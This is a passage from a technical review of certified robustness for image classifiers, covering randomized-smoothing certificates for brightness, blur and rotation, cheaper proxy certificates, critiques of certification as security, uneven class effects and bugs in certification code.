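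A vote over too few copies can also give the wrong label, even when the certificate holds. Suppose 85% of an image's randomly brightened copies get the correct label, just enough to certify brightness changes of ±0.4. Under the worst attack in that range, the certificate guarantees only that about 51.5% of copies will still be labelled correctly. A vote over 100 copies could then pick the wrong class about 35% of the time. The defender can take more copies or have the classifier abstain when the vote is close, but some attackers may only want to make it abstain.

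### Cheaper certificates that are sometimes wrong

With pixel noise, a defender can certify every incoming image, but each certificate takes thousands of network runs. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of these runs with a *proxy certificate*, in which the base classifier runs on a single noisy copy of the image and the prediction passes if the predicted class's score exceeds a threshold.

The defender sets the threshold using a few hundred unlabelled images from the same source as future inputs, and runs the full certificate once on each. Images that pass cannot cause a false approval within the certified radius, so only those that fail matter. If n is the number of images, r the attacker's ℓ2 radius and 5% the tolerated error rate, the threshold must satisfy

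(1 + number of failed images the proxy approves) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

The right-hand side is below 5% because an attack can make approval more likely, and the usual Gaussian bound limits how much. With σ = 0.5, it is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. Even with 500 images, the left-hand side is at least 1/501, or 0.2%, so it cannot meet the 0.08% limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues list no result for this method at a radius of 0.75.

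At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, the proxy reduced the number of network runs per image from 2,000 to 51, 50 of which are used to choose the label. Certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5%, although the 48.5% includes approvals that may be wrong. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy fell from 47.6% to 28.0%. The defender can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an image. This combination approved slightly more images than the full certificate alone, but still took 829 runs per image on average.

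The saving comes from giving up the guarantee for each image. The proxy limits only the average rate of false approvals, measured as a share of all inputs. If it approves 56% of inputs, a 5% limit allows about one approval in eleven to be wrong. In the test at radius 0.14, false approvals made up 2.3% of inputs. They may be more common in rare classes, and the limit no longer applies if the source of the images changes. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets.

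The experiments covered pixel noise and words inserted into text, not semantic transformations. The proof should carry over to brightness if random brightness shifts replace the pixel noise. Certifying brightness shifts of up to ±0.4, using random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.4, would lower the permitted rate to 0.4%, so the defender would need at least about 250 calibration images. Rotation would be harder because the Gaussian bound would have to cover the pixel distance across the whole range of angles at once.

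### Other software, other crops and real objects

A rotation certificate covers the rotated versions of one known image that one particular program can produce. In their ImageNet experiments, Li and colleagues shrink and crop each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels before rotating it. An attacker is more likely to rotate the full-size photograph and let the classifier's software shrink it afterwards. The two resulting images look alike but have different pixel values, so a certificate for one does not automatically cover the other.

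Some of the TSS certificates include an ℓ2 allowance of 0.05 for such differences, but this is very small on ImageNet. It would let an attacker change 162 of an image's 150,528 pixel values by one grey level each. The table compares the allowance with some simple differences, calculated for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Difference between the coded image and the received one | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
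| Allowance in the TSS experiments | 0.05 |
| One white pixel on black, shifted half a pixel with bicubic instead of bilinear interpolation, in one colour channel | 0.09 |
| Typical rounding to 8 bits inside the circular mask | 0.39 |
| Camera noise with a standard deviation of one grey level, inside the mask | 1.3 |
| A black-and-white edge 100 pixels long, moved by one pixel, in one colour channel | 10 |

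The defender can certify a larger allowance, but the allowance and the nearest-sample distance must together fit within the certified radius, which is at most about 1.5 on ImageNet. This may be enough to cover rounding and small interpolation differences, but not a long, sharp edge moving by a pixel. For a known program, such as one that uses bicubic interpolation, the defender could instead calculate new distance bounds and certify the program's rotations directly.

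Cropping usually shifts the picture too. Rotating an image by 30° about a point 10 pixels from its centre is the same as rotating it about its centre and then shifting it by 5.2 pixels, and no TSS certificate covers that combination.

Rotating a camera about its line of sight is the closest physical equivalent of the certified rotation, although the new photograph will have different noise and perhaps different lighting. But if a car turns by 30° on the road, a new photograph shows a different side of it, and rotating the first photograph can't reproduce that view.

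Li and colleagues use corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to model physical attacks, but software also generates these images from the original files. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, TSS averaged 67.4% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for an undefended network and about 65.5% for AugMix. On corrupted ImageNet images, AugMix was ahead of TSS. The CIFAR-10 result for TSS is a measured accuracy without a certificate.

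### Certifying an image that is already blurred

When a brightness change causes no clipping, a certificate for the received image also covers the original, because darkening undoes brightening. More blur cannot undo blur, so although a certificate for a sharp image covers its blurred versions, a certificate for a blurred image covers only blurrier versions and not the sharp original.

Zargarbashi and colleagues illustrate the general problem with text. If the attacker inserts words, the defender needs a certificate that covers deleting them. For blur, the defender would have to cover every sharper image that could have produced the received one.

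The exponential noise from the TSS blur certificate shows how much harder this is. Suppose an attacker blurs an image with squared radius α, and the defender smooths over further blur with mean m. The copies of the received image then correspond to those copies of the original with a squared radius above α, which make up a share e^(−α/m) of the total. The received image gives no information about the rest. Even if every copy of the received image gets label A, the worst base classifier could give all the sharper copies another label. Class A is certain to win the vote on the original only if

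e^(−α/m) > ½, or α < m · ln 2.

If the noise has mean m = 10, the defender can certify a squared radius of at most 6.9 from the blurred image alone, which is a kernel radius of 2.6 pixels. With the sharp original and 100,000 copies, the defender can certify squared radii up to 89 using the same noise. Covering a squared radius of 36 from the blurred image alone would need a mean above 52, which would blur most copies heavily.

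### Does certification make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure and may even reduce its security. They write mainly about pixel noise, but most of their arguments also apply to semantic transformations.

Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that a certificate cannot show whether someone has tampered with an image, because an attacked image can lie well inside the region of the wrong class and be certified there. Defenders of certification can reply that such an attack must exceed the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that if the attacker stayed within the radius around the received image, the original has the same label. The reply does not work for rotation with TSS, where defenders have to rely on certified accuracy instead.

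Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. Someone who knows the certified radius can skip the changes that are sure to fail and search farther out. Cullen and colleagues cite their own earlier attack based on this idea and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The guarantee still holds within the radius. For rotation, an attacker gains little from knowing the radius, since trying every whole degree within ±30° takes only 61 queries.

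Attackers can also use a kind of change that the defender did not certify. By a formula in the position paper, an ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet does not rule out attacks that change each pixel value by only about two-thirds of a grey level. Semantic certificates partly address this problem because they cover large changes that pixel-noise certificates miss, but an attacker needs only one transformation that they don't cover. Covering more transformations at once also lowers certified accuracy.

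Cullen and colleagues also complain that papers rarely report enough about computing time, memory and performance on realistic data for practitioners to choose a method. They cite the VNN-COMP competition as a model, but it compares only deterministic verifiers. The complaint is fair for semantic transformations, where many comparisons come from the developers of one of the methods being compared. Their objection that users cannot interpret a radius of 2 is weaker here, because a rotation range of 30° is easy to picture.

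Their broadest concern is "security theatre", where users trust the word "guarantee" and neglect other protections. They agree that partial protection is still an improvement, but think a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit. They answer the objection that these tools are still meant for experts by arguing that other people will also rely on the results. Their evidence is mostly an analogy with differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise, and they call for research on how users understand certificates. The warning is reasonable, but they do not measure how often certificates mislead people.

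### Uneven effects across classes

Average accuracy can hide large losses in a few classes. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2021), Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues show that smoothing with added noise can shrink the region in which a classifier returns a given class, so some classes lose more accuracy than others. Training on noisy images does not necessarily prevent this.

Smoothing can make a classifier mislabel images that it would otherwise get right. Suppose a base classifier recognises a night scene only when the brightness changes by less than 0.2 in either direction, and gives all other copies the same wrong label. With Gaussian brightness noise of standard deviation 0.4, only 38% of copies fall within that range. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label, so it mislabels even the unaltered photograph. A class that the base classifier recognises over a wide enough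 range of brightness would lose no accuracy.

The 2021 paper did not test smoothing over semantic parameters such as brightness or blur, but its results are relevant to rotation and scaling in TSS, which uses ordinary pixel noise for those transformations. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not accuracy by class. Their ImageNet sample could not reveal differences between classes, since 500 images leave at least half of the 1,000 classes without an example. On CIFAR-10, the same sample size gives about 50 images per class, enough to detect only large differences.

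### Bugs in the code behind the proofs

Both main smoothing methods for rotation had bugs in their early code. One bug led Fischer and colleagues to correct their paper. Adel Bibi, who co-wrote *DeformRS*, found another in the first version of TSS. Li and colleagues thank him for finding it but don't describe it or say how it affected their results.

These bugs do not disprove the theorems, but a certificate also depends on the code that calculates it. The stated error rate of 0.1% covers only bad luck in sampling, not the chance that a program uses the wrong formula or applies a transformation incorrectly.

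In Li and colleagues' experiments, certified accuracy never exceeds accuracy under attack, which they take as confirmation that their certificates are valid. This check is useful but weak, because a few dozen false certificates could go unnoticed. For rotation on ImageNet, for example, the two figures differ by 37 images. A stronger test would attack each certified image separately, since a single success beyond what sampling error can explain would reveal a fault.

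Both groups have published their code, which lets others look for further mistakes. Cullen and colleagues also recommend building shared, carefully audited software, as differential privacy researchers have done with OpenDP. They cite attacks that exploit rounding in computer arithmetic, which can defeat a classifier's certificate even when the programmer has implemented the formula correctly.
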